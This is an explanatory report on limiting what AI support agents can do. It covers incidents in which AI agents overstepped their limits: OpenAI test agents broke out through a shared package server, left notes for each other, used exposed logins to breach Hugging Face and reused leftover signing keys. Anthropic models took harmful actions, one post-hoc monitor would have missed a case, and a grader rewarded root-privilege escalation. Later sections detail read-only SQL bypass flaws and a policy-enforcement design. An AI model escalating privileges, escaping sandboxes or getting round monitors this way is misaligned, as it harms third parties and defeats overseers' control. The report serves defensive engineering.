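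In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a message reminding the model to touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when this message was the last thing in its input, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns came after the message. In a support agent's input, hundreds of turns may come between a rule at the top of the instructions and the point where it applies.

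Newer models did better, though how much better is unclear. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at risk. The permission reviewer in He and colleagues' experiments failed similarly when it accepted that the user had approved an action. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably in tests. The company believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been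 properly cut off from the internet.

Anthropic made these findings about its own models. It has given METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, wide access to investigate the same incidents.

### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

The most serious case so far involved many agents at once. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of what followed to an internal research model, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol running with reduced safeguards.

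The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could fetch software from an internal package server. Many runs shared this server and a single credential for it. The credential also let agents write to the server, and they began leaving notes there for one another. Later they found previously unknown flaws in the server and used it to reach the internet, where they looked for solutions to their test tasks. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. To get in, they used logins that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed, then flaws in the company's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its live servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories.

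OpenAI had earlier chances to stop this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package server. The responders took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the route the agents had used, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to reach the internet. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says AI-assisted detection first revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its agents might be responsible.

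Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July a different internal model came across signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Deleting the accounts an agent created is not enough if the keys it took still work. Responders also have to replace the keys and clear any shared storage that the next agent can read.

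OpenAI attributed the agents' behaviour partly to the tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents also joined in more often when OpenAI let them work for longer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as part of the explanation. One of Anthropic's incidents also began when a model could not abort its task.

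Training had reinforced privilege escalation. In one training task, an agent had to give a post on a test website a particular update time, but the interface had no control for setting it. The agent discovered that its browser ran with root privileges, which the browser did not need, and used them to give itself root access to the machine and change the time. The grader rewarded this as a success, so the task taught the model that excess privileges were worth looking for. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the main model.

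The behaviour depends heavily on the harness and the instructions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that running the models with a production harness and its standing instructions could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure on these tasks more than a hundredfold. A support agent built on a released product is therefore likely to be much safer than the agents in this incident, which ran without those protections. A company that builds its own harness may also lack them.

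OpenAI's models also affected third parties other than Hugging Face. By late September the company had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Some cases involved bypassed access controls or exposed credentials, while in others agents had only posted unwanted material on websites. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security problem and now attributes it to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

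### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs

Agents can also overreach with tools they are allowed to use. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) tested this with 544 simulated scenarios in areas such as databases, healthcare and business. In each, an agent received a task and six tools, three with low privileges and three with high privileges. Human reviewers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 had checked that any of the six could do the task, so an agent should never need a high-privilege tool. GPT-5.2 was also one of the models tested.

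Let $p(t)$ be the privilege level of tool $t$, and let $\mathcal{U}_i(x)$ be the tools that would suffice for task $x$ and that the agent has not yet ruled out at step $i$. Choosing a tool $t_h$ is over-privileged if

$$\exists\, t_\ell \in \mathcal{U}_i(x) \text{ such that } p(t_\ell) < p(t_h).$$

This is similar to Ji and colleagues' idea of comparing an action with what the request needs. But Yang and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves, so they knew in advance what each one needed.

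An agent had up to five turns, and the low-privilege tools sometimes returned temporary faults such as connection errors. Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. Small open models had the highest rates, at 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 55.9 per cent for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent.

Failures made GPT-5.2 much more likely to choose a powerful tool. It chose one straight away in only 5 scenarios. In 13 more, it switched to a powerful tool after one low-privilege tool failed, and in another 35 it switched after two failed. A connection error is not evidence of insufficient privileges, so the agent had no good reason to expect a more powerful tool to work better, even if a human engineer might also lose patience after two failures.

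The first of three remedies Yang and colleagues tried was AgentAlign, which trains models to refuse harmful tasks. It cut one Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but the model's unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. On a Mistral model, unnecessary use fell from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent. Refusing harmful tasks therefore seems to be a separate skill from avoiding needlessly powerful tools on harmless ones.

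In the next test, the prompt included a security principle telling the agent to prefer low privileges and to retry before using higher ones. This helped, but less so once tools began to fail, which is also when most of GPT-5.2's escalations occurred.

Training aimed at the problem worked better. The researchers first showed models examples of careful tool choice, then used reinforcement learning with a reward that favoured finishing with low-privilege tools and penalised switching to higher-privilege ones too early. Qwen3-8B's rate of overreach fell from 64.9 to 27.0 per cent. The best retrained model, a smaller Qwen model that reasons before answering, still overreached in 18.9 per cent of scenarios. Scores on general tests hardly changed, with the largest drop about 4 per cent.

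Yang and colleagues acknowledge the experiment's limits: the tools were simulated, every task had several interchangeable tools, and no interaction lasted more than five turns. Developers have released newer models since the experiment, so the rates for individual models may be out of date.

### Additions to the support agent's threat list

All of the following cases can happen without an attacker. Most would require only a support agent with a few more tools than the company intended, or a machine with more on it than intended.

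| What sets it off | What the support agent might do | Where something similar happened |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misjudges the scope of a task | It closes every ticket about an outage when asked to close one customer's duplicates | Reports collected by Zhong and colleagues |
| The harness drops an instruction from a long conversation | It changes tickets that the employee had told it an hour ago to leave alone | Reports collected by Zhong and colleagues |
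| A narrow tool fails | It gets an error from the tool for single tickets and uses one for bulk edits | Simulations by Yang and colleagues |
| The task needs access that the agent lacks | It looks for another login on the machine | Internal use at Anthropic |
| The task is impossible and the agent has no way to stop | It keeps probing other systems | Tests at OpenAI |
| An earlier run has left a key behind | It uses the key to act as an administrator | Tests at OpenAI |

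### Changing the model or limiting what it can reach

A company can use models that are less likely to take actions they weren't asked to take, or it can block those actions. One argument for better models is that permission checks can't detect some harmful actions, such as a support agent resolving a ticket when an employee asked only for a summary. The company has to rely on the agent's judgement in such cases, at least until it builds a checker that compares the agent's actions with the employee's request.

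Walls also fail. OpenAI's agents found flaws that the makers of the software didn't know about, and they broke out again three days after responders had found them in control of the package server. A persistent agent makes even a good barrier look weak. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, independently of the others. After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is

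$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Agents that learn from their failures, or share notes, should do better than that. Reducing the number of attempts is therefore very valuable, and the hundredfold drop OpenAI measured suggests large reductions are possible. Anthropic makes a similar argument for improving the model, writing that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail."

Nobody can yet show that a model will behave. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not predict its incidents, and training models to refuse harmful tasks did not teach them restraint with tools. Training can also accidentally teach a model to overstep, as it did when OpenAI's grader rewarded an agent for giving itself root access. Even after successful interventions, models misbehaved at rates such as 19 or 30 per cent in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Ordinary use is much less likely to provoke it,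 but involves far more completions.

Limiting what an agent can access works regardless of why the agent tries something. In Yang and colleagues' scenarios, removing the three powerful tools would have brought the over-privileged rate to zero for all eleven models, without any training. This was easy only because the researchers knew the weaker tools would suffice. A real company often won't know this for every task, but it may know it for most, such as when the support agent never needs a refund tool.

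Most companies also control the limits on an agent's access. A business that rents a model from Anthropic or OpenAI can't retrain it, though it can choose a more careful model and write better instructions. But the business does decide which credentials the harness holds, which tools it offers and which machines it can reach. Such a company should restrict access first and treat the model's good behaviour as a second layer. If it relied on good behaviour first, the safety of its customer records would depend on a rate of misbehaviour it can't measure.

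Tight limits can provoke the behaviour they are meant to stop, which is the strongest objection to them. Mythos Preview made its attempts most often when it lacked the access its task required, and some users in Zhong and colleagues' study switched off sandboxes because they blocked ordinary work. This is a reason to fit the limits to the job and give the agent an acceptable way to fail. The support agent should have a tool for reporting what blocked it and ending the run when it can't complete a task, and the company should count that as a proper result. Someone can then decide whether to widen the agent's access, and make any change from an account the agent can't reach.

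## Building a read-only view that cannot write

The support agent spends most of its time reading tickets, customer records and help articles. The company can start to limit what the agent can change by making sure that none of this reading alters anything. But several tools that their makers described as read-only have let callers delete tables or run programs on the database's host.

### What counts as a read

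Suppose an operation $o$ takes arguments $a$ while the system is in state $s$. It returns a result $r$ and leaves the system in state $s'$:

$$o(s, a) = (r, s').$$

The strictest definition of a read would require $s' = s$, but hardly any real operation meets it. Even looking up a ticket adds a line to a log and may fill a cache. A more practical definition starts with the part of the state that the company wants to protect, written $P(s)$. The operation is side-effect-free with respect to that part if

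$$P(s') = P(s) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and every } a.$$

For the support agent, $P$ should include tickets, customer records, payments, settings, permissions, queued jobs and any outside service the operation can contact. If every operation on an interface meets this condition, even an attacker who fully controls the agent can't change the protected state through that interface.

Most failures occur because the definition must hold for every $a$. A tool that takes a database query as its argument may behave correctly for thousands of ordinary queries and still fail because of one unusual query.

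An operation's name also doesn't show whether it can write. In SQL, the language of most business databases, the command SELECT reads rows. But a SELECT can also call functions stored in the database that update data or disconnect other users, as described in *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public catalogue of software flaws.

A tool that can fetch any web address is not read-only. By convention, a GET request fetches a page and other kinds of request make changes, but many sites confirm an email address or cancel a subscription as soon as someone opens a link.

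The same convention caused a serious flaw in Kubernetes, a system for running programs in containers across many machines. Administrators routinely gave monitoring tools permission to send only GET requests to the service controlling each machine, and that service treated every GET as a read. But a connection using WebSocket, a two-way protocol, always opens with a GET, even when it will carry commands to run inside a container. A monitoring tool with "read" permission could therefore run commands in any container on the machines it could reach.

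Helton reported the problem and counted 69 affected installation packages, but the maintainers said the behaviour was intended. By then the system offered separate permissions for metrics, statistics and logs that don't allow running commands, and Kubernetes (2026) made them a permanent feature in April. The old permission still works, so administrators have to remove it from each monitoring tool themselves.

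### MCP's read-only label

An MCP server can label any of its tools with `readOnlyHint`, meaning that the tool does not modify its environment, but the protocol does not check whether the label is true. According to Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a harness should never base decisions about using a tool on labels from a server it doesn't trust.

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how anyone could use a label they couldn't trust. Model Context Protocol (2026) recounts that the designers chose to call every label a hint and let each harness decide how much weight to give it. Harnesses most often use the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, so a false read-only label can remove the step at which a person would have noticed the write. The maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee.

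If a tool has no label, the harness should assume that it can write. Many tools have no label. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined 98,291 tools in July 2026 and found that 74 per cent had at least one of MCP's four behavioural labels. But a single publisher supplied 45 per cent of the tools and labelled all of them. Among the remaining tools, 47 per cent had no label. In a smaller sample, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found labels on 325 of 1,856 tools. These figures do not measure how many of the labels are accurate, and Trofimov and Novikov did not call any of the tools.

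Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, came closer to measuring accuracy by comparing tools' descriptions with their code. Let $\Psi_{\text{claim}}$ be the effects that a description discloses and $\Psi_{\text{act}}$ the effects that the code produces. The tool has undeclared side effects if

$$\Psi_{\text{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}}.$$

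A description that mentions only reading discloses no effects, so any effect at all breaks the rule.

The researchers used a language model to check 17,030 tools and flagged 1,907 of them (11 per cent). The main problem in about a quarter of the flagged tools was an undeclared side effect, such as changing stored data, sending data elsewhere or using excessive resources. Most of the others had descriptions that misstated their purpose, often by promising features that the code lacked. When people checked a sample by hand, they found 8 false alarms among 200 flagged tools and 5 misses among 200 cleared ones. Since the model cleared far more tools than it flagged, the true total is probably nearer 2,200, although five misses are too few for a precise estimate.

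One of the flagged tools was described as executing queries "safely" on a salary database, but its code ran any SQL it received and saved the changes.

### Seven places to enforce read-only access

A company can enforce the limit at several points between the model and the data. This table orders them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Where the limit sits | What it stops | What can still get through |
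|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Many accidental writes | Writes prompted by injected text, or by an obstacle the agent wants to get round |
| Check on how the query begins | Queries that openly start with a write | A second statement after the first, and functions with side effects |
| List of banned words | The write commands on the list | Commands the authors forgot, or that a query spells differently |
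| Parser | Forbidden kinds of statement, however they are spelled | Parts of the query it doesn't check, and text the database interprets differently |
| Read-only transaction | Writes to ordinary tables, even inside functions | Anything sent after the transaction ends, and effects outside the tables |
| Database account without write rights | Direct writes to tables, whatever the query's wording | Functions that run with another account's rights, and changes to session settings |
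| Separate copy of the data | Changes to the original | Anything that uses a link or a login leading back to the original |

An instruction not to write takes almost no effort to add, so there is little reason to leave it out. But such an instruction did not stop an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from trying to post a GitHub comment.

### Why checks on the text keep failing

ExecuteAutomation's database server checked only that each query began with SELECT, a flaw registered as CVE-2025-59333. The library that passed queries to the database accepted several statements in one string, so a write could follow the SELECT. A single SELECT could also call a function with side effects. The vulnerability database OSV recommends rejecting chained statements and restricting the database account's permissions.

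Adding a list of banned words did not prevent writes through the read-only tool in ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their databases. Sawicki's *CVE-2026-48774* reports that the tool rejected queries containing certain words and required each query to begin in an approved way, but it used a connection that allowed several statements in one query. In a test, the second statement in a query renamed a table, while the tool returned only the result of the harmless first statement. Anyone reviewing the tool's replies would have seen just a successful read. ProxySQL fixed the flaw in version 4.0.9. Among other repairs, Sawicki recommends turning off multiple statements on the connection itself, so that a mistake in the check does less damage.

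AWS Labs, which publishes open-source tools from Amazon's cloud business, also relied on a list of banned words in its server for PostgreSQL, a widely used database. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) attributes one flaw to an incomplete list. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* describes the repair in more detail. The old list banned SET, a command that changes a session's settings, but the check looked for SET as a separate word and missed a function whose name begins with it. Putting a function's name in quotation marks could also defeat the check. The list also omitted functions that make the database contact other machines, including the internal service from which cloud machines often obtain credentials.

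The second flaw, described in AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), was more serious. In the server's default read-only mode, a crafted query could run operating system commands on the database's host. The attack worked only if the server's database account was a superuser, which is exempt from normal permission checks, or had a specific right to run programs. Version 1.1.7 fixed both flaws.

AWS's server for MySQL, another common database, had a similar problem. Comments inside a query could get a forbidden statement past the check. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) calls the read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and says that the real boundary is the database user's permissions.

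A parser is better than a word list because it splits a query into its grammatical parts and can reject everything except a few approved forms. But it has to check every part. Postgres MCP Pro, an independent server, had a list of approved functions for its restricted mode. According to VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function*, the server did not apply this list to functions in the part of the query that names the data source. An attacker could use this gap to read files from the database's host. Callahan (2026), in *Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security*, reported in early September that a fix was under review but had not been released.

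All these checks depend on predicting what the database will do with a piece of text. The query language has many functions, and administrators can add more, so the prediction has to be right in a great many cases. It is usually easier to have the database enforce the limit.

### The transaction that ended too soon

A transaction groups database statements so that they succeed or fail together. In a read-only transaction, PostgreSQL rejects any statement that would write to an ordinary table. It checks this when it executes the statement, so an attacker can't evade the check by writing the statement in an unusual way.

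Anthropic's reference Postgres server, which many people installed, relied on this feature. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes how the server handled each query.

1. It took a database connection from a shared pool and opened a read-only transaction.
2. It passed the agent's text to the database driver.
3. It rolled back the transaction, which should have undone any changes, and returned the connection to the pool.

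Step 2 was weak because the driver accepted several statements at once. The agent's text could end the read-only transaction and then write to the database, and the rollback had no effect because no transaction was open. A chatbot user who persuaded the agent to pass on such text could delete every table if the account had permission. In Anderson's terms, the reference monitor was not tamper-proof, because the program it controlled could switch it off.

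The fix uses a prepared statement, a form of query in which PostgreSQL accepts only one statement at a time. The server also discards each connection after use, so one caller's settings can't carry over to the next. In Datadog's example, a caller sets a time limit of one millisecond and other people's queries fail, which a restricted account would not have prevented.

A researcher reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Anthropic fixed the source code in May 2025 and archived the project, but did not release a fixed package. In August 2025, the vulnerable package still had about 21,000 downloads a week.

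The same mistake turned up in pgAdmin, a tool for managing Postgres databases. Its AI assistant ran model-written SQL inside a read-only transaction, and the driver again accepted several statements. OSV's *CVE-2026-12045* (2026) explains that an attacker could plant text in a database row or comment, and the assistant might read it and produce a query that ended the transaction. OSV's *CVE-2026-17351* (2026) describes what happened next.

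- Version 9.16 used a parser to insist on a single statement that only read data. But the parser and PostgreSQL had different rules for a backslash before a quotation mark. Text that counted as one statement in the parser could run as four in the database.
- A proposed repair asked the driver to use a prepared statement. Under pgAdmin's default settings, the driver silently ignored this request.
- Version 9.17 changed the setting on the assistant's own connection, so PostgreSQL itself now rejects multiple statements. The developers confirmed this by running the attack against a live database.

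These failures may be common. *MCP Servers for SQL* (Vivek, 2026) reports that the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand found ways around read-only mode in 14 SQL servers in July 2026, including the official server for the MariaDB database. The reported causes were gaps in lists of banned words, poor checks that let extra statements through, and tools that pasted their arguments straight into SQL. The article's details may be unreliable, because Vivek runs a company that sells a competing product and the article misdates Datadog's study by eight months. Still, all three causes are plausible, and the first two match the flaws above.

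Even an intact read-only transaction can have side effects. PostgreSQL treats changes to tables as writes, but not disconnecting another user or sending a query's results to an outside program.

### Accounts and copies

An agent with a restricted account still has no right to change a table, even if it closes the transaction or fools the parser. AWS calls this the strongest control and recommends a dedicated account that can only connect to the database and read the groups of tables the agent needs. The company should never connect the agent as a superuser or as the database's main administrator. AWS also recommends making the account's transactions read-only by default. This is a useful backup, but withholding write permissions matters more because PostgreSQL lets a session change its own default.

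Stored functions are the main gap. An administrator can create a function that runs with its owner's rights, much like the licence Hardy's compiler had. An account that can only read tables might then change them by calling the function. *MCP database servers’ “read-only mode” is a string check* lists this as a remaining weakness even in a server that parses queries properly. PostgreSQL lets every account call new functions by default, so an administrator has to withdraw that right and restore it only for reviewed functions.

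A separate copy protects the original even if the agent gains full control of the copy, as long as nothing on the copy lets the agent reach the original. An exact replica in PostgreSQL rejects changes to its tables from every account, including superusers. But it contains everything in the original, including the hashed passwords of database accounts. An export of selected columns is safer because it can leave out such data. With either kind of copy, the agent still needs a restricted account, since a superuser might run programs on the copy's host or use a stored login to reach another database.

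Copies can also be out of date. An hour's delay is acceptable for an agent that compiles monthly statistics, but it might lead the support agent to tell a customer that a ticket is still open after a colleague has closed it.

### The choice for the support agent

The support agent should read the live database through an account without write rights, and it should not write its own SQL. Instead, the company can give it a few fixed operations, such as fetching one ticket by number or searching tickets by date and status. Developers write each query in advance, and the agent supplies only the values. The database driver sends those values separately from the SQL, so the database never interprets them as commands. Developers can also check what counts as a read much more easily, because they have only a handful of queries to examine.

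*Introducing SQL MCP Server* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a similar design, in which the model names the records it wants and ordinary code builds the query. Administrators choose which tables and fields each role can use. By default, however, all seven standard tools are on, including the four that create, update and delete records and run stored procedures, which are routines kept in the database. The introductory example also grants anonymous users every operation on a customer table. For a read-only view, the company would have to turn off those four tools and grant the agent's role only read access.

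Fixed operations can't answer questions that nobody anticipated. If a manager wants to know which product had the most reopened tickets after an update, an agent that writes SQL would be more useful. The company should then give the agent a separate copy of the database, again with a restricted account. Single prepared statements, read-only transactions, fresh connections and a time limit on queries would add protection with little effort. A parser could give clearer error messages and spot suspicious queries, but the company shouldn't depend on it.

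### When a read reveals a credential

The guarantee that no sequence of reads can change anything applies only to the read-only interface itself. If a read returns a password for another system the agent can reach, the agent can log in and write there. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly through logins that users had accidentally exposed.

Tools can expose credentials in unexpected places. Shi and colleagues found a tool that was supposed to repeat a message but added a secret key to its reply. Callahan reports that the gap in Postgres MCP Pro could expose credentials and encryption keys stored on the host. AWS warns that powerful database accounts can read the internal tables where PostgreSQL keeps hashed passwords and logins for other servers. These leaks can all happen without changing any data, so even an accurate read-only label would not warn of them.

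The support agent's tickets are likely to contain credentials too. Customers paste passwords into messages, and staff may put an access key in an internal note. Someone may forward a password reset email, whose link works as a temporary credential. If the agent can also fetch web pages, it might open the link simply to understand the customer's message.

| What to leave out of the view | Why |
|---|---|
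| Password hashes, login tokens and the database's internal account tables | They may let the agent log in as someone else |
| Settings for connected services | They often contain keys for sending email or taking payments |
| Links that reset a password, confirm a change or approve a request | Opening the link may carry out the action |
| Configuration files and environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program) | Programs often keep their own passwords there |
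| Credentials that people have typed into tickets | Rules about columns can't separate them from the rest of the message |

The company should list the columns the agent may see, rather than those it may not. If a developer later adds a column of access tokens, it will stay hidden until someone adds it to the list. The same list should limit which columns the agent can search or sort by, since the agent might otherwise infer hidden values from the results. A database view, a stored query that behaves like a table, can enforce the list if the agent's account can read the view but not the tables behind it.

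Leaving data out of the view also limits leaks. Read-only access prevents an agent from copying private data into a database record that an attacker can read, but Willison (2025) still considered the risk enormous. The agent may have an email tool or another way to send out what it has read. Model Context Protocol notes that the risk of a tool for searching email depends on which other tools the agent can use in the same session.

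For free text, the company can run a scanner that redacts anything resembling a password, key or reset link before the ticket reaches the agent. Scanners work best on keys with a recognisable format and will miss some ordinary-looking passwords, which is another reason to keep the agent away from systems that accept them. When the scanner finds a working key, the company should also replace that key, because the original message is still in the database and other people may have read it.

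## Sending every write through a checked action interface

A support agent with a read-only view can summarise tickets, but some of its tasks require changing a ticket's status. The company can allow this by offering the agent a few named actions and running every request through a checker outside the model. Giving the agent a second account that can write to the ticket database would be quicker, but anyone who can steer the agent could then use that account to rewrite or delete any ticket.

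### From write access to named actions

A typed action has a name and a fixed list of arguments, each with a declared type. For example, `set_ticket_status` takes a ticket number and one of three statuses. The agent has nowhere to put a table name, a query or a command, so the checker doesn't have to predict what a piece of text will do. The checks on SQL kept failing at that prediction. A tool such as `update_record`, which accepts any table and any fields, also has typed arguments, but they can express almost any change.

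To choose the actions, the company can list the jobs that staff give the agent and the change each one requires. The actions should not take any argument that the checker can look up. If the agent emails customers, `email_customer` should take a ticket number and a message, and the checker should fetch the address from the customer's record. If an attacker plants a different address in the ticket, the agent then cannot pass it to `email_customer` as the recipient.

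Some agents work through a browser and produce only clicks and keystrokes. For these, Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, which applies its rules to the web requests these actions produce. A request to post a comment has the same meaning whichever buttons the agent pressed. But ceLLMate needs the website's developers to explain what the site's requests mean.

Removing an action from the list the model sees can help it choose sensibly, but does not prevent it from requesting that action. The model may come across the action's name in a help article and request it, so the checker must still refuse.

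### One call from start to finish

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) sets out a full design for such a checker, called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE). "Out of band" means that the rules, the agent's identity and the log travel by a route the agent can neither read nor alter. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues, 2026) had argued for such routes a few months earlier, using a group of agents that traded investments for separate clients. Both teams work at Redpanda, which runs a fuller version of OBPE in production. The version they released is a prototype that works with imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, two products for tracking work requests.

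OBPE has two levels of rules. The data owner, here the team responsible for the ticket database, limits what any agent may do with the database. Each agent's developers can then write a stricter policy for their agent. Suppose an employee asks the French office's support agent to resolve ticket 4182.

1. The platform attaches the agent's registered identity to the call, outside the arguments. If the agent could state its own identity, it could claim to be an agent with no policy of its own, and only the owner's looser rules would apply.
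2. A connector, which is ordinary code written for the ticket system, translates the call into terms that the rules can use. The action is a status change, the resource is ticket 4182, and the argument is "resolved". The connector also supplies facts about the ticket, such as its team and priority.
3. The checker decides whether to deny, defer or permit the call. Every call starts out denied, and only an owner's rule can make it eligible. Either policy can then tighten the result. To defer a call is to hold it, without sending anything to the ticket system, until someone outside the agent decides.
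4. The checker narrows the request. For a search, it adds conditions and lowers the maximum number of results. For a change, it can remove fields that the agent may not set.
5. The checker sends the request to the ticket system with a credential that the agent never holds. This credential is also an outer limit, since no policy can grant more than the account itself can do.
6. The checker filters the reply. It drops forbidden records, then forbidden fields, then masks text that looks like a password or key, and finally cleans up details such as error messages. The order matters because a rule about teams can't work after the team field has gone.
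7. The checker logs the decision and everything it altered, in a place the agent can't reach.

Step 6 is easy to forget for writes. Many systems respond to a small update by returning the entire record, so an agent that changed one status could receive the customer's phone number and private notes along with the confirmation.

In symbols, the checker's input is

$$\kappa = (A, a, o, x, h),$$

where $A$ is the agent, $a$ the action, $o$ the resource, $x$ the arguments, and $h$ any trusted facts from outside, such as the time of day. From this and the two policies, it computes a plan

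$$\Pi = (g, \rho, \eta),$$

where $g$ is the decision, $\rho$ the narrowed request and $\eta$ the instructions for filtering the reply. A denied call has neither of the last two. A deferred call has a narrowed request but no filtering instructions, because there is no reply yet. No language model takes part in this calculation, so the same inputs always produce the same plan.

OBPE returns a plain failure for a denied call and a pending status for a deferred one, without naming the rule that applied. This makes it harder for an attacker to work out the policy, although Millstone and colleagues do not claim to prevent someone from doing so by trial and error. But an agent that doesn't know why a call failed may keep trying other routes, as several agents at Anthropic and OpenAI did when something blocked them. A reasonable compromise would be to tell the agent only that the action is unavailable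 for this task, and to point it to the tool for reporting what blocked it.

### Three requests from the support agent

Suppose the owner's policy lets support agents set the status of any ticket, and the French agent's policy restricts it to the French office's tickets. Ticket 4182 belongs to that office, so the checker permits the change. The ticket system returns the full record, but the checker passes only the ticket number and new status to the agent.

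A customer's message then persuades the agent to request a refund. The connector includes the refund action because the billing agent uses it, but no owner's rule permits it for support agents, so the checker denies the call. Even if the support agent's developers added a rule to its own policy permitting refunds of up to €20, the checker would still deny the call, because the agent's policy can't make a call eligible. If no other agent used this connector, the company could leave the refund action out of it.

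In the third case, the employee asks the agent to set ticket 4190 to "pending" and add a note. The agent sends an update with three fields: the status, the note, and `refund_approved`, which it has set to "true" because the customer said so in their message. The owner lets support agents write only the first two, so the checker removes the third and sends the rest.

Removing a field is safe only if the ticket system leaves missing fields unchanged. Some systems replace the entire record with what they receive, so a missing field could erase a stored value. The released prototype removes fields only from partial updates in its imitation of Jira, where a missing field means no change.

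The full model has a more general rule for deciding which fields an agent may write. Let $c(A)$ be how easily someone could corrupt agent $A$, and let $\ell_w(f)$ be the most corruptible writer that field $f$ can tolerate. A value may reach the field only if

$$c(A) \preceq_w \ell_w(f).$$

An agent that reads messages from strangers can be allowed to write notes, but it shouldn't be able to change a field that approves refunds, even if its instructions are excellent. The prototype implements a simpler version of the checked action interface, with a list of fields the agent is permitted to change.

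When the checker removes the field that approves a refund, the agent may still tell the employee that it has approved the refund. Millstone and colleagues say that the operator must make such alterations visible to the person responsible. For a field this consequential, refusing the whole call is probably better, since an attempt to approve a refund suggests that something has already gone wrong. Removal is more suitable for fields that an agent includes by accident, such as a "last edited by" entry copied from a record it just read.

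### Why an agent's policy can only narrow the owner's

The French agent's developers could not grant it refunds because of a rule that holds for every call. Let $\Pi_S$ be the plan under the owner's policy alone, and $\Pi_{S,A}$ the plan once the agent's policy is added. Let $\mathcal{T}(\Pi)$ be the set of all exchanges that a plan allows, where an exchange includes both the action sent to the ticket system and the data that may come back. Then

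$$\mathcal{T}(\Pi_{S,A}) \subseteq \mathcal{T}(\Pi_S).$$

Everything that the agent can do under both policies, it could already have done under the owner's policy alone. The credential $C$ adds another limit, so any exchange $t$ that really happens satisfies

$$t \in \mathcal{T}(C) \cap \mathcal{T}(\Pi_{S,A}).$$

The proof has two parts. First, only the owner's rules can make a call eligible, so the agent's policy can't add a new kind of call. Second, the checker combines the remaining restrictions with operations that can only shrink the result. If the owner returns the fields $F_S$ and the agent's policy keeps $F_A$, the agent receives the fields in both, and

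$$F_S \cap F_A \subseteq F_S.$$

The other parts work the same way. The checker takes the strictest decision among deny, defer and permit, applies the lowest limit on the number of results, and requires all search conditions to be met at once.

Suppose the owner allows searches that return up to 500 tickets, with each ticket's number, status, subject and team. The French agent's policy limits it to 100 French tickets and lists the number, status, subject and customer's phone number as fields to return. The agent gets at most 100 French tickets with the number, status and subject, but not the phone number, because the owner never granted it. The checker can apply the rules in any order and get the same result, because intersections and minimums don't depend on order.

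The rule compares what two plans allow, not the records they return. A search of all tickets might reach its limit after returning 500 German ones, while a narrower search returns 100 French ones that the first search never reached. This is not a problem, because the owner's policy allowed the agent to see the French tickets too.

The guarantee does not cover everything. The owner can raise the ceiling by adding another permit. Masking may miss some passwords in free text. An agent that can search by a removed field may still infer its value.

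### The five conditions

Millstone and colleagues prove their results only under five conditions, and each gives the company something to check.

1. The platform attaches the agent's identity outside the arguments, and every relevant call and its complete reply pass through the checker. The connector also has to expose every field that a rule may need. This is complete mediation, with the addition of a trustworthy identity.
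2. The checker denies any call that no owner's rule permits. The comparison between the two plans also assumes that the policies, credential and outside facts stay fixed. If the owner widens a rule overnight, today's plan may allow more than yesterday's.
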